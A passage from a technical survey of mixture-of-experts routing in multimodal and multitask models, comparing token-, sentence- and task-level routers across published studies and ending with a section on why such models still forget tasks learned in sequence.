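On ImageNet, token-level routing closed 85% of the gap between shared and separate weights, and task-level routing closed 94%. On masked text, token-level routing closed 65% and task-level routing again closed 94%. The choice of router therefore mattered more for language modelling than for image classification.

The modality-level router closed 83% of the gap on ImageNet, even though it cannot separate the image tokens of classification from those of captioning. Most of the improvement there therefore required neither a task label nor a complete separation of the tasks, and some of it may come from the extra stored weights. This result weakens Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that information about the task is critical for resolving interference.

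For masked text, the modality-level router closed only 58% of the gap. It sends captions and masked sentences to the same experts because both consist of text tokens, while the task-level router can separate them. This result is the clearest evidence in the table that a task label helps.

Partial sharing helped captioning. All five routers did better than separate weights for each task, where the captioning weights were trained only on captioning data. The attribute-level router did best, perhaps because it can distinguish input tokens from target tokens within a task, which a task-level router cannot do.

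The two kinds of routing differed more in running time than in accuracy. Token-level routing took 2.2 times as long to run as the dense model, while task-level routing took no longer than the dense model. Part of this speed advantage depends on merging Uni-Perceiver's linear experts in advance.

### Reading the instruction in 2024

*MoME* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a router should read the token, the instruction or both. The researchers used a vision-language model based on Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and added several small adapters beside each feed-forward layer. Each router picked one adapter. They encoded the instruction with a separate text encoder because the many image tokens would outweigh it in a plain average over tokens.

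They trained on 24 datasets in four groups: general questions and captions, locating a described object, describing a marked region, and documents.

| Router reads | General | Locating | Describing regions | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No router, one adapter | 74.5 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 31.7 | 57.3 |
| Token | 75.4 | 66.1 | 58.1 | 32.1 | 57.9 |
| Token and instruction | 75.6 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 58.2 |
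| Instruction | 75.6 | 67.0 | 60.9 | 32.3 | 58.9 |

The instruction-based router scored 1.0 points higher than the token-based one on average. About two-thirds of this gap came from region-description tasks, where the token-based router did worse than a single adapter. The two routers' scores hardly differed on general and document tasks.

After training, the instruction-based router used different adapters for different types of tasks, although it had no task labels. Adding a load-balancing loss lowered its average score to 57.9, which eliminated its advantage over the token-based router. Balancing may have pushed inputs from the same task towards different adapters.

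Routing the visual features had a much larger effect. Shen and colleagues combined three vision encoders, each suited to a different kind of image task. With a single adapter in the language model, summing the three sets of features gave an average score of 62.9, and weighting them according to the instruction gave 69.4. Replacing the single adapter with instruction-routed adapters then added only 0.5 points.

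In the example of the photographed shop sign, a token-level router receives the same image tokens for captioning the photo and for reading the sign. But if the instruction changes the mix of visual features, the image tokens differ before they reach the language model, so the two tasks can receive different visual detail whichever kind of router the model uses.

### What experts specialise in

*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) examined what experts learn under each kind of routing, which a comparison of scores does not show. It used small text-only models based on GPT-2, with an MoE layer in place of every feed-forward layer. The router assigned experts either to single tokens or to whole sequences of 1,024 tokens, a form of sentence-level routing.

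On Wikipedia text in English, German, French and Italian, they varied the number of experts. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Experts | Active experts | Token-level | Sentence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10.76 | 10.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.91 | 10.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 9.47 | 10.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.19 | 11.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 9.71 | 10.11 |

With two experts and both active, every input uses all the parameters, and the router only decides how much each expert contributes. Going from two experts to six steadily improved the token-level model but not the sentence-level one. The sentence-level model performed about as well as a dense model with the same number of active parameters, which had a perplexity of 10.83.

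A likely reason is that most long stretches of text contain a similar mix of names, punctuation, verbs and numbers. Routing by sequence therefore sends each expert nearly every kind of token, while routing by token sends each expert a narrower range.

The experts also specialised differently under the two kinds of routing. Fan and colleagues ran the trained models on exam questions from several subject areas. Under sentence-level routing, some subjects weakly favoured particular experts, and the pattern hardly depended on the language. Under token-level routing, the router spread each subject's tokens almost evenly across the experts, but not each language's. Fan and colleagues attribute this unevenness to differences in how the tokeniser splits the languages into word pieces.

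*OpenMoE* (2024) found the same focus on individual tokens in a larger text model, whose router mostly sent a given token to the same experts regardless of context. However, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) suggests that earlier models may have shown little specialisation by meaning because they had only 8 to 32 experts. Avinash's results from a model with 64 experts per layer are consistent with this.

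Specialisation did not depend much on training the router. When Fan and colleagues froze the router at its random starting weights, perplexity was 9.81 with token-level routing and 10.60 with sentence-level routing, slightly better than with trained routers. When they drew new random router weights at every step, perplexity rose to about 11.7 in both cases. A stable division of the inputs therefore mattered more than a learned one, since the rest of the model could adapt to an arbitrary division that stayed fixed.

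### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MoTE* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent comparison, using instructional videos and five tasks: recognising the current step, predicting the next one, recognising the overall activity, and forecasting the remaining steps with or without the name of the activity. All five tasks use the same videos, so the visual input alone does not identify the task.

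Each layer had five routed experts and a sixth that processed every token. All six began as full copies of the feed-forward network in a pretrained one-billion-parameter language model. The comparison kept these experts and changed only how the model used the five routed ones.

| Use of the five experts | Current step | Next step | Activity | Forecast | Forecast, activity given | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
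| All for every input | 64.4 | 49.8 | 93.2 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| One per token, learned | 63.7 | 49.5 | 93.8 | 48.5 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| One per input, learned | 64.9 | 50.3 | 93.6 | 49.2 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| One per task, fixed | 65.1 | 50.3 | 94.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 | 62.9 |

Fixed assignment by task did best, 1.5 points ahead of token-level routing. The two forecasting tasks account for about three-fifths of that lead. They require an ordered list of steps rather than a single answer, so their outputs differ most from those of the other tasks.

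The version in the first row stores the same weights as the others and uses more of them for each input, but it still scored 1.4 points below the task-level version. Extra storage or computation therefore can't explain the difference, so the separation of tasks is the likely cause. This makes the result stronger evidence than a comparison with an ordinary dense model. However, the differences are small, and the paper gives a single score for each version.

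Capacity still contributed to the full model's result. A comparable dense model with one billion parameters averaged 59.3, so adding the copied networks raised the average by 2.2 points even when every input used all of them. Another version avoided copying by dividing the feed-forward networks of an 8-billion-parameter model into six parts. It averaged 60.3, below the 61.8 of an earlier dense model of that size. Each input used only one task's part and the shared part, about a third of the original network, so the benefit of separation may not have made up for the lost capacity.

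*Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) compared the two kinds of routing in text-only embedding models, which convert text into vectors for uses such as search. Each input began with the name of the task, so a token-level router could use it too. Routing by task label also did better here on average (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test across datasets).

Nandakumar and colleagues found no such advantage in their one-layer text model. Rewarding task-based routing made the experts match the tasks more clearly, which makes them easier to interpret, but accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. It was often slightly higher when the model had more experts.

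*Mixture of States* (2025) found that image generation gave better results when the router made a separate choice for each token in the prompt than when it made a single choice for the whole prompt. This is only indirect evidence about MoE layers, because the router selects which internal representations to pass to the image generator rather than choosing experts.

### Why fixed assignment and sentence averages can fail

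Fixed assignment came last in the translation study but first in the video study. In the translation study, it did poorly only when translating out of English, where it scored 10.2, far below the dense model's 17.5. When translating into English, it scored 25.0, slightly above token-level routing. Kudugunta and colleagues do not explain why the results differed between the two directions.

Fixed assignment may have done worse because it prevented useful sharing between languages. In the larger model, a learned router given the target language let Urdu, Telugu and Tamil share an expert, and also Turkish, Uzbek and Ukrainian, but sent Spanish and Catalan to different experts. These groups only partly follow language families, so a developer would be unlikely to choose them in advance. Lack of data for small languages cannot fully explain the result, because fixed assignment also did worse than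 the dense model on language pairs with plenty of data.

The video model was better suited to fixed assignment. Its experts started from a trained network instead of random weights, so no expert had to learn language from one task's examples alone. An always-on expert also let the tasks share common features. With five experts for five tasks, the developers did not have to decide which tasks should share an assigned expert.

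Fan and colleagues also tried fixed assignment, sending each of the four languages to different experts. Perplexity was 11.72, compared with 11.61 for a learned router that chose two experts for each sequence and used the same two in every layer. The description suggests that each language used only one expert in the fixed version. If so, that version had fewer active weights, which could explain the gap, so the comparison does not show that learning the assignment helped.

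Choosing separately in each layer had a clearer benefit, lowering perplexity from 11.61 to 10.67. Four experts give six possible pairs, so a router that chooses one pair for the whole model has six possible paths, while one that chooses a pair in each of 12 layers has $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion. Learned task-level routers also choose separately in each layer.

Sentence-level routing failed in translation for a different reason. Most of its scores were close to or above the dense model's, but English to Russian fell from 21.1 to 15.1 and English to Chinese from 17.2 to 7.2. These drops brought its average down to 19.9, about the same as the dense model's 20.0. Without these drops, the average would have been about 20.4, still well below the 22.6 for token-level routing.

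The averaging may explain why it struggled to translate out of English. A tag at the start of each source sentence names the target language. When the source language varies, every word helps to identify the task, but when all the sources are English, only the tag shows whether the target is French or Chinese. In a plain average over a 30-token sentence, the tag has a weight of one-thirtieth.

Other ways of summarizing the input avoid this dilution. Shen and colleagues encoded the instruction separately. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a method for adding routed adapters to a model, uses the last token's vector when it routes a whole sequence, because causal attention allows that token to contain information from all the others. The poor result in translation is therefore evidence against plain averaging rather than against making one choice per input.

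### The label and the granularity

Ali and colleagues separated the effect of knowing the task from the effect of using the same experts for every token in an input. In their model, switching from learned routing per token to learned routing per input added 0.7 points, and routing by task label instead added another 0.8.

Shen and colleagues first added the instruction to a token-level router's input, which raised the average by 0.3 points. They then removed the token from the input, so that all tokens took the same route, and the average rose by another 0.7. Here granularity appears to matter more than the added information, although differences this small may partly be noise.

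Results from other studies vary too much to give a general ratio. Each figure below is the change relative to token-level routing in the same study.

| Study | Measure | One choice per input, no task label | Choice by task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudugunta and colleagues, same routing throughout | BLEU | −2.7 | +0.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet accuracy | not tested | +0.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Average over four task groups | +1.0 | not tested |
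| Ali and colleagues | Average accuracy | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, best sentence-level router | Average over eight benchmarks | −0.1 | −2.3 |

The negative result for a task label comes from Yang and colleagues' very uneven division of the data. The tasks in the video study had clearer boundaries, and each had one output format. How the data is divided into tasks may therefore matter as much as whether the router receives a task label.

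A task label can also help when the router could already infer the task. In the translation models, the input included a tag for the target language, and attention could carry it to every token. In the embedding models, the text included the task's name. Labels still improved the results in both cases, so they must provide something besides information. They may make routing more stable, because a learned router's choices change as the model trains, while a label assigns a task's data consistently. The good performance of frozen random routers supports this explanation when the assignment is fixed, but a learned task-level router can still change its choices during training.

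Token-level routers sometimes divide inputs almost as task-level routers would, without being given task labels. *Mediator* (2025), which combines language models fine-tuned for different tasks, reports that trained token-level routers often chose the expert for the input's task. In such cases, adding a task label would change few routing choices and could bring little improvement.

Routing all of a task's tokens the same way can also prevent tasks from helping each other. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* compared token gradients from image understanding with those from image generation. The tasks conflicted overall, but 32% of the token pairs had gradients with a positive inner product. Separating the tasks completely would remove these helpful interactions too.

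### Larger models and more experts

The advantage of conditional routing over a dense model may shrink as models grow, as interference often does. In Uni-Perceiver, the attribute-level router raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.0 points in the tiny model, 1.1 in the base model and 0.7 in the large one, but the two larger models had experts only in every second layer. On video classification, the gain rose from 2.3 points in the base model to 2.6 in the large one. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between token-level and task-level routing at these sizes.

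The number of experts has also grown. The comparisons in image, video and text models used few experts, and the first translation comparison used 32. Current vision-language models often have 128 or more per layer, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of MoE design, tested token-level routing with up to 1,024. In Fan and colleagues' small models, adding experts helped token-level routing but not sentence-level routing. In the translation models, task-level routing lost its advantage when the number of experts rose to 128. Both results suggest that the older comparisons may underestimate token-level routing in current models, although the 128-expert translation comparison also involved more data, more languages and a larger network.

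Activating more experts could partly offset this. In the small text models, going from one active expert to three lowered perplexity by 1.46 with sentence-level routing and by 0.48 with token-level routing. Task-level routers similarly limit the weights available to each input, and current models often activate eight or more experts instead of one or two. None of these comparisons tested task-level routing in a vision-language model with that many active experts.

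The speed advantage may also be smaller in practice. Kudugunta and colleagues measured throughput while translating only from English to German, which is a more favourable case than serving many tasks at once.

In all the studies that used task labels, each input had one known task. Ali and colleagues also trained a small text model to infer the task from the user's prompt. It made no errors on the test prompts, about ten for each of the five tasks, but none of those prompts were ambiguous or combined several tasks, such as describing a street and reading out the signs in it.

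## Routers that use both the task and the token

Token-level routing cannot separate two tasks at an image token that has the same vector in both, and task-level routing cannot separate the different tokens of one task. A router with separate weights for each task avoids both limits. Its scores are

$$s = W_t\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the token's vector and $W_t$ is the router matrix of task $t$. In the example of the photographed shop sign, captioning's matrix could send the 20 image tokens that show the sign to experts 1 and 3, while reading's matrix sent them to experts 1 and 4. Both tasks would then train expert 1 on lettering, and each would have a second expert to itself. The rest of the photograph could take other routes.

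The extra routers are small. With eight experts and vectors of length 384, a linear router has 3,072 weights, while one feed-forward expert with 1,536 hidden units has about 1.2 million. However, the model needs a task label for every input. Some designs avoid this requirement by grouping similar instructions, and others use the task only during training, to guide a token-level router.

### A separate router for each task

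Recommendation systems already used a separate router for each task before 2022, when M³ViT applied the idea to vision transformers, which process images without language. M³ViT replaced feed-forward layers with MoE layers and gave each task its own routing over the shared experts. It activated the same number of experts, four, for every task.

Mod-Squad, from 2023, added a training objective. According to Bo and colleagues, it maximises the mutual information between tasks and experts, which measures how much easier it is to predict a token's expert if one knows the task:

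$$I(T;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid T).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. $H(E)$ is high when the total load is even across experts, and $H(E \mid T)$ is low when each task uses only a few of them. The objective therefore both balances the experts and separates the tasks. With two equally common tasks and four experts, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two tasks, if each task splits its tokens evenly between two experts of its own. It is 0.37 bits if one task sends 70% of its tokens to expert 1, the other sends 70% to expert 2, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other three experts. If both tasks use all four experts equally, it is 0, although an ordinary load-balancing loss would be the same as in the first case.

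*AdaMV-MoE* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also lets the number of active experts differ between tasks. Every task starts with one expert per token. When a task's loss on held-out data has not improved for 2,000 training steps, the method activates one more expert. If the loss then reaches a new best, the extra expert stays and the method keeps checking. If another 2,000 steps bring no improvement, the method removes the expert it just added and fixes the number for that task for the rest of training.

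The AdaMV-MoE paper tests this on classifying ImageNet photographs and on detecting and outlining objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The scores below are for its smallest model, which has six layers. AdaMV-MoE has eight experts in every second layer.

| Model | Classification | Detection | Outlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dense models | 73.0 | 39.8 | 36.1 |
| One dense model | 68.3 | 36.4 | 34.0 |
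| One larger dense model | 70.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| M³ViT | 72.1 | 38.5 | 35.2 |
| AdaMV-MoE with one router for all tasks | 72.6 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| AdaMV-MoE with a fixed number of experts | 72.0 | 38.6 | 35.2 |
| AdaMV-MoE | 73.0 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

The full version of AdaMV-MoE nearly matches separate models. But its comparison with the shared dense models is unequal, because AdaMV-MoE trained for 300,000 steps on classification alone and then 200,000 steps on all tasks, while the dense models trained for only 200,000 steps. At a larger size, where the dense version has 91 million parameters, AdaMV-MoE raised classification by 4.4 points and detection by less than 0.1. The extra classification training could explain this pattern.

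Comparing versions of AdaMV-MoE is more informative. Separate routers added 1.5 points to detection and 0.4 to classification. Letting the number of experts vary added 0.4 points to detection and 1.0 to classification, though part of this gain may come from activating more weights.

The routers only partly separated the tasks. They favoured experts 1 and 6 for classification, and experts 1, 3 and 7 for detection and outlining. Their choices also depended on the token. In classification, most background patches went to the same two experts, while patches on the main object went to a wider range. As with token-level routing, a server must keep all the experts in memory, so this design loses the main practical advantage of task-level routing.

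Increasing the number of experts from eight to 32 lowered the detection score to 36.3, no better than the dense model. Using MoE layers only in the early part of the network gave 69.4% on classification, compared with 73.2% when they were only in the later part. This fits the stronger interference in late layers of Uni-Perceiver.

A recent study suggests that much of the benefit of such designs may come from added capacity rather than routing. In *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction*, Zhuge, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank experts on top of a frozen vision model for five tasks that label images pixel by pixel. Each task's router takes the average of the image's tokens as input and selects eight of 16 experts. The full model improved on a baseline with only trained output layers by 8.9% on average. With the same number of trained weights,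 a single adapter shared by all tasks gave an improvement of 8.5%, only 0.4 points less, and separate adapters for each task gave 8.3%.

### Groups found from the instructions

Gou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Cluster-Conditional LoRA Experts for Vision-Language Instruction Tuning*, replaced task labels with groups that an algorithm finds from the instructions. They first trained InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, separately on captioning data, question-answering data and both combined. On five of seven unseen datasets, a model trained on one kind of data beat the model trained on both, which did better on the other two. They therefore wanted a model to separate tasks without losing the benefits of training on them together.

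MoCLE turns each training instruction into a vector with a small pretrained text encoder, then uses k-means to group similar instructions into 64 clusters. Each cluster has a learned embedding, which a router in each layer uses to pick one of four LoRA experts. Within a layer, all tokens of an input go to the same expert, and several clusters can share an expert. MoCLE assigns a new instruction to the nearest cluster, so the user doesn't need to name a task.

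A fifth expert, the universal expert, processes every input. If the chosen expert $e$ has gate weight $G$, the output is

$$y = W_0x + G\,W_e x + (1-G)\,W_u x,$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, and $W_e$ and $W_u$ are the additions from the chosen and universal experts. The router divides its scores by a temperature before the softmax, and the temperature controls how much the universal expert contributes. With scores of 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0 and a temperature of 0.05, the chosen expert gets a weight of 0.61 and the universal expert 0.39. At a temperature of 0.01, the universal expert's weight falls below 0.01.

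Gou and colleagues compared four kinds of router, each with the same four experts and no universal expert. The average covers six datasets that the model had not seen in training, including TextVQA and one on spatial relations.

| Router reads | Average | Spatial relations | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No router, one LoRA addition | 60.0 | 62.8 | 49.4 |
| Token | 58.1 | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| Average of the instruction's tokens | 59.7 | 56.6 | 47.0 |
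| Name of the dataset | 60.8 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| Cluster | 61.8 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
| Cluster, with the universal expert | 63.3 | 64.7 | 57.1 |

Cluster routing beat the sentence-level router by 2 points, about two-thirds of which came from TextVQA. But without a universal expert, every router did worse on spatial relations than a single LoRA. Gou and colleagues attribute this to each expert seeing fewer instructions. Replacing the universal expert with a second routed expert gave an average of only 60.4, so the universal expert's benefit does not come simply from using more weights per input.

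MoCLE and the sentence-level router differ more in their routing maps than in their scores. In the layer that Gou and colleagues plotted, MoCLE sent question-answering datasets to one expert and question-writing datasets to another. The sentence-level router spread each dataset over several experts, in similar shares for different datasets. By the formula for conflict under routing, this leaves most of the conflict in place.

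MoCLE's map is clear partly because its router takes only the cluster as input, and instructions from one dataset usually fall into few clusters. Routing by dataset name must produce an even clearer map by dataset, yet it scored a point lower than cluster routing. One reason is that a single dataset can contain several tasks. For example, LLaVA-150K includes conversations, reasoning questions and detailed descriptions, which MoCLE can send to different experts.

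Cluster routing scored slightly below the token-level router when Yang and colleagues reimplemented it in MoE-LLaVA. They used full-size experts and different benchmarks, so cluster routing's advantage may depend on small LoRA experts or on testing with unseen datasets.

The number of clusters also matters. Four clusters gave poor results because different tasks shared a cluster. Using 256 did worse than 64, perhaps because two phrasings of the same request could go to different experts. Gou and colleagues left out load balancing because they found it could disrupt specialisation, which agrees with the effect of balancing on the instruction-based router in MoME.

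### Training a token-level router to follow the task

*TAG-MoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a token-level router and uses task information only in training. Its model generates and edits images, and these tasks have opposing requirements. For example, adding sunglasses to a portrait should leave almost everything else unchanged, while placing the same person in a new scene should change almost everything except the person.

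A vision-language model first tags every training example with the scope and type of the change and what must stay the same. The sunglasses request gets the tags "local editing" and "object editing", plus tags for preserving identity, background and style. Each tag has a learned vector, and the sum of an example's tag vectors, $\mathbf{s}$, describes its task.

The method then averages the router's scores over all $T$ tokens and all $L$ MoE layers:

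$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L} S_{l,t}.$$

With four experts, $\mathbf{g}$ consists of four numbers that summarise how much the input used each expert. A small network tries to predict the task description from these numbers, and training adds the loss

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos(\hat{\mathbf{s}}, \mathbf{s}),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ is the prediction. The routers can lower this loss by using the experts in different proportions for different tasks. Individual tokens can still go to different experts, and the finished model needs no tags.

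This is a loose constraint. Suppose one task sends all its tokens to expert 1 in the first MoE layer and expert 2 in the second, and another task does the reverse. The tasks share no experts in either layer, but their averages across the layers are identical. The loss would also be zero, and so give the routers no guidance, if all the tag vectors pointed the same way.

The model has MoE layers in its last ten blocks, and each image token uses one of four experts. The scores below measure how well the output preserves the subject, face or style of a reference image.

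| Model | Subject | Face | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same active parameters | 0.720 | 0.354 | 0.518 |
| MoE without the alignment loss | 0.736 | 0.378 | 0.525 |
| MoE with the alignment loss | 0.762 | 0.464 | 0.568 |

The MoE versions with and without the loss have the same experts, so capacity cannot explain the difference between them. The loss accounts for 62% to 85% of the total gain over the dense model. This is one of the larger benefits of steering a router, but Xu and colleagues report only one score per version. On three other measures in the same comparison, the scores are almost identical to those the paper gives for other companies' models, which reduces confidence in the whole comparison.

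Nandakumar and colleagues prove that in a simpler case, a one-layer text model that recalls facts, one expert per task is enough if each expert is sufficiently large. If a task has $m$ sentence patterns of at most $L$ words and fewer than $N$ facts, its expert needs at most $Lm + N$ neurons. For example, a task with five patterns of up to ten words and about 200 facts would need at most about 250 neurons. With suitable weights, a model of this size gives almost all its probability to valid next words.

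The theorem proves that this solution exists, but not that training finds it or that it is more accurate than sharing weights. The same paper proves that a dense one-layer transformer can also solve all the tasks, with a separate group of neurons for each. The advantage of routing in this setting is that the model can skip the neurons it does not need.

Nandakumar and colleagues tested whether a training objective could produce such routes, using facts from Wikidata. They used 10 to 40 tasks and up to nine experts, so tasks had to share experts, unlike in the theorem. They assigned an expert to each task and added the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the router gives the assigned expert. With 20 tasks and seven experts, ordinary training and training with load balancing both spread each task over many experts. With the routing loss, each task went mostly to one expert.

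Accuracy changed much less. Training with the routing loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in 14 of the 16 settings with more than one expert, and the average gain across all 16 was 1.1 percentage points. The largest gain was from 86.9% to 90.7%, with 20 tasks and nine experts.

### Guidance by modality or type of output

Guidance by modality needs no task labels, because the model knows which tokens come from the image. Bo and colleagues argue that a fixed label is too crude, since attention mixes information from images and text as tokens pass through the layers. Their method gives each token a soft score $M$, which starts at 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token. After each attention layer it becomes

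$$M' = \frac{\lVert a\rVert\,\bar M + \lVert x\rVert\,M}{\lVert a\rVert + \lVert x\rVert},$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $a$ is what attention adds to it, and $\bar M$ is the attention-weighted average score of the tokens it attends to. If a text token attends mostly to the image, so that $\bar M = 0.8$, and $a$ is half as long as $x$, its score rises from 0 to 0.27. A second version estimates the score from how closely the token's vector resembles typical image or text vectors in that layer.

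The method then sorts the experts into eight groups by how much text they process. It rewards mutual information between a token's soft score and the group that receives it, and balances the load only within each group. Bo and colleagues tested four MoE language models, each extended to process images, on ten image benchmarks and six text-only ones. The method raised scores by an average of 0.9% on the image benchmarks and 4.2% on the text-only ones, compared with an unguided token-level router.

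They also measured how much experts specialised by modality, on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). These results are for DeepSeekMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer. The changes are relative to the unguided router.

| Guidance | Specialisation index | Image benchmarks | Text-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups and balancing within them only | 0.42 | +0.9% | +3.0% |
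| Soft scores from attention | 0.49 | +1.8% | +6.2% |
| Soft scores from typical vectors | 0.44 | +1.3% | +4.2% |
| Fixed modality labels instead of soft scores | 0.90 | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| Half the experts reserved for each modality | 1.00 | −3.9% | −26.2% |

Changing only the method's load balancing produced about half of the best version's gain, so relaxing the pressure to use experts equally may matter about as much as the modality signal.

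Reserving experts reduced performance most on text-only tasks, probably because the language models had already learned from text with all their experts, and the rule then took half of them away. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shukor and colleagues found that a fixed modality rule also performed worse than a learned router in models trained from scratch.

Specialisation did have a practical benefit. When Bo and colleagues split another model, OLMoE, across two processors, they could place experts specialised in the same modality on the same processor. On one benchmark, this cut the share of image-token transfers between processors during prompt processing from 97.7% to 15.0%. The first word of the answer arrived 10% sooner with one request at a time and 22% sooner with eight.

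The type of output can separate image understanding from image generation, although modality cannot distinguish two tasks that both read an image and write text. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Resolving Task Objective Conflicts in Unified Model via Task-Aware Mixture-of-Experts*, built this separation into a model called UniDecouple. One router learns from task labels during training and sends each token to either the understanding or the generation group of experts. A second router picks experts within that group, and a shared expert processes every token.

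The two tasks interfered with each other only slightly. Training on both lowered the score on POPE, a test of whether a model describes objects that are not there, from 86.9 to 86.2, and the score on GenEval, which checks whether generated images match their prompts, from 0.74 to 0.73. UniDecouple scored 87.2 on POPE and 0.76 on GenEval, higher than the single-task versions. Removing interference could at most restore the single-task scores, so the rest of the gain must come from something else, such as added capacity, further training or help between the tasks. Zhang and Tang report that both the task router and the shared expert improved the results, but they give no figures for models without them.

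### Clearer specialisation and better results

The scores do not show a direct link between a clear routing map and resolved task conflicts, although developers often present such a map as evidence that the conflicts are resolved. In DeepSeekMoE, moderate specialisation by modality did best and complete specialisation did worst. In OLMoE, the way the experts came to specialise mattered more than the degree of specialisation. Two methods produced nearly the same specialisation index, 0.62 and 0.65, but one raised text-only scores by 6.7% and the other lowered them by 1.1%.

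Specialisation can also be a by-product of load balancing and have no effect on the output, as Ge and colleagues found in Kimi-VL. A routing map shows where tokens go, but not whether their gradients would have conflicted in a shared expert or whether the tasks lost useful training data when the router separated them.

The advantage of an unguided token-level router is that it can share an expert between tasks wherever sharing lowers the loss, without anyone deciding in advance which tasks belong together. Guidance is most justified when the router's input lacks information that matters for choosing an expert. Most token vectors already contain information about modality, which may be why guidance by modality improved image benchmarks only slightly. They may contain no information about the task, as when a photograph comes before the instruction in a model with causal attention.

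When image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, an alignment loss on a single token-level router can change only how the words are routed. To route the image tokens by task as well, the model would need separate routers, a router that reads the instruction, or a copy of the question before the image. TAG-MoE avoids this limit because image tokens in its diffusion transformer can attend to the instruction.

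Steering also carries over any mistakes in the groups it relies on. Gou and colleagues' universal expert gives the model a path that does not depend on the cluster, and it helped most on spatial relations, where cluster routing alone had hurt performance. Clear routes can be useful even when accuracy stays the same, because they reduce traffic between processors and make the model easier to interpret.

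## Why mixture-of-experts models still forget

In joint training, two tasks can share an expert without much harm, because training on each task keeps correcting the changes made by training on the other. In sequential training, once training on a task has ended, the loss no longer penalizes updates that hurt performance on it, so even a partial overlap between tasks can cause forgetting.

In vision-language models trained on one task after another, a plain MoE has forgotten about as much as a single shared adapter, even though a new task trains only the experts that its tokens reach.

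### Three sources of forgetting

Take an input from an old task. In some MoE layer it has the vector $x$, the router has the matrix $W$ and the experts have the weights $E$, so the output is $y(x, W, E)$. Training on a new task can change all three, to $x'$, $W'$ and $E'$. The change in the output is then a sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned} y(x',W',E') - y(x,W,E) ={}& \big[y(x',W',E') - y(x',W',E)\big] && \text{(overwritten experts)}\\ &+ \big[y(x',W',E) - y(x',W,E)\big] && \text{(changed router)}\\ &+ \big[y(x',W,E) - y(x,W,E)\big] && \text{(changed shared layers)} \end{aligned}$$

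Suppose $x$ is 1 and the router sends it to expert 1, which doubles it, so the output is 2. If training on the new task changes expert 1 to multiply by 1.5, the output falls to 1.5. If the router changes instead and sends $x$ to expert 2, which multiplies by −1, the output is −1, although expert 1 is intact. If the attention layers below change so that expert 1 receives 0.8, the output is 1.6.

Routing can drift even if the router's weights stay fixed, because changes in the shared layers may cause the router to send $x'$ to different experts than $x$. Adding experts can also change the routes. In the first worked example of an MoE layer, a token had scores of 2.0 and 1.0 for its two chosen experts. If a developer adds a fifth expert and training gives it a score of 2.5 for this token, the new expert displaces the one with 1.0 and takes 62% of the gate weight, even if the old experts and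 their scores stay the same.

### Eight tasks in sequence

CoIN, a 2024 benchmark, is a common test of forgetting in vision-language models. It turns eight datasets into question-answering tasks and presents them in a fixed order.

| Task | What the model must do | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Answer science questions, about half of them without an image | 12,726 |
| TextVQA | Answer questions about text in photographs | 34,602 |
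| ImageNet | Name the object in a photograph | 129,833 |
| GQA | Reason about objects and their relations | 72,140 |
| VizWiz | Answer visually impaired people's questions about their photographs | 20,523 |
| RefCOCO | Give the coordinates of a described region | 55,885 |
| VQAv2 | Answer general questions about images | 82,783 |
| OCR-VQA | Answer questions by reading text in images | 165,348 |

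The tasks' answers differ in form as well as content. ScienceQA requires an option letter, RefCOCO requires coordinates, and most other tasks require a word or short phrase.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Token's Dilemma*, compared several ways of training LLaVA-1.5 on this sequence. They froze the weights of the 7-billion-parameter version, taken before its instruction tuning, and trained only LoRA additions. Their BWT averages over all eight tasks, including the last, whose change is always zero, so its values are seven-eighths of what the earlier formula would give.

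| Trained weights | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 64.9 | 41.8 | −23.1 |
| A fixed set of LoRA experts with a router | 66.1 | 43.9 | −22.2 |
| A new adapter for each task, no router | 68.2 | 45.0 | −23.2 |
| New experts for each task, old ones frozen | 66.4 | 49.7 | −16.7 |
| The same, with load balancing | 66.2 | 50.8 | −15.4 |
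| The same, with guidance for ambiguous tokens | 61.5 | 54.4 | −7.0 |
| LLaVA-DyMoE (guidance and two further losses) | 61.7 | 57.0 | −4.7 |

The first column of numbers, the average accuracy on each task just after training on it, equals final accuracy minus BWT.

Splitting one adapter into a fixed set of experts reduced forgetting by only 0.9 points. With a fixed set, later tasks can change both the router and the experts that earlier tasks rely on. Adding experts for each task and freezing the old ones prevents the old ones from being overwritten, but backward transfer (BWT) was still −16.7. The shared layers were frozen too, so the remaining loss must come from routing, because old-task tokens went to experts that had never trained on them.

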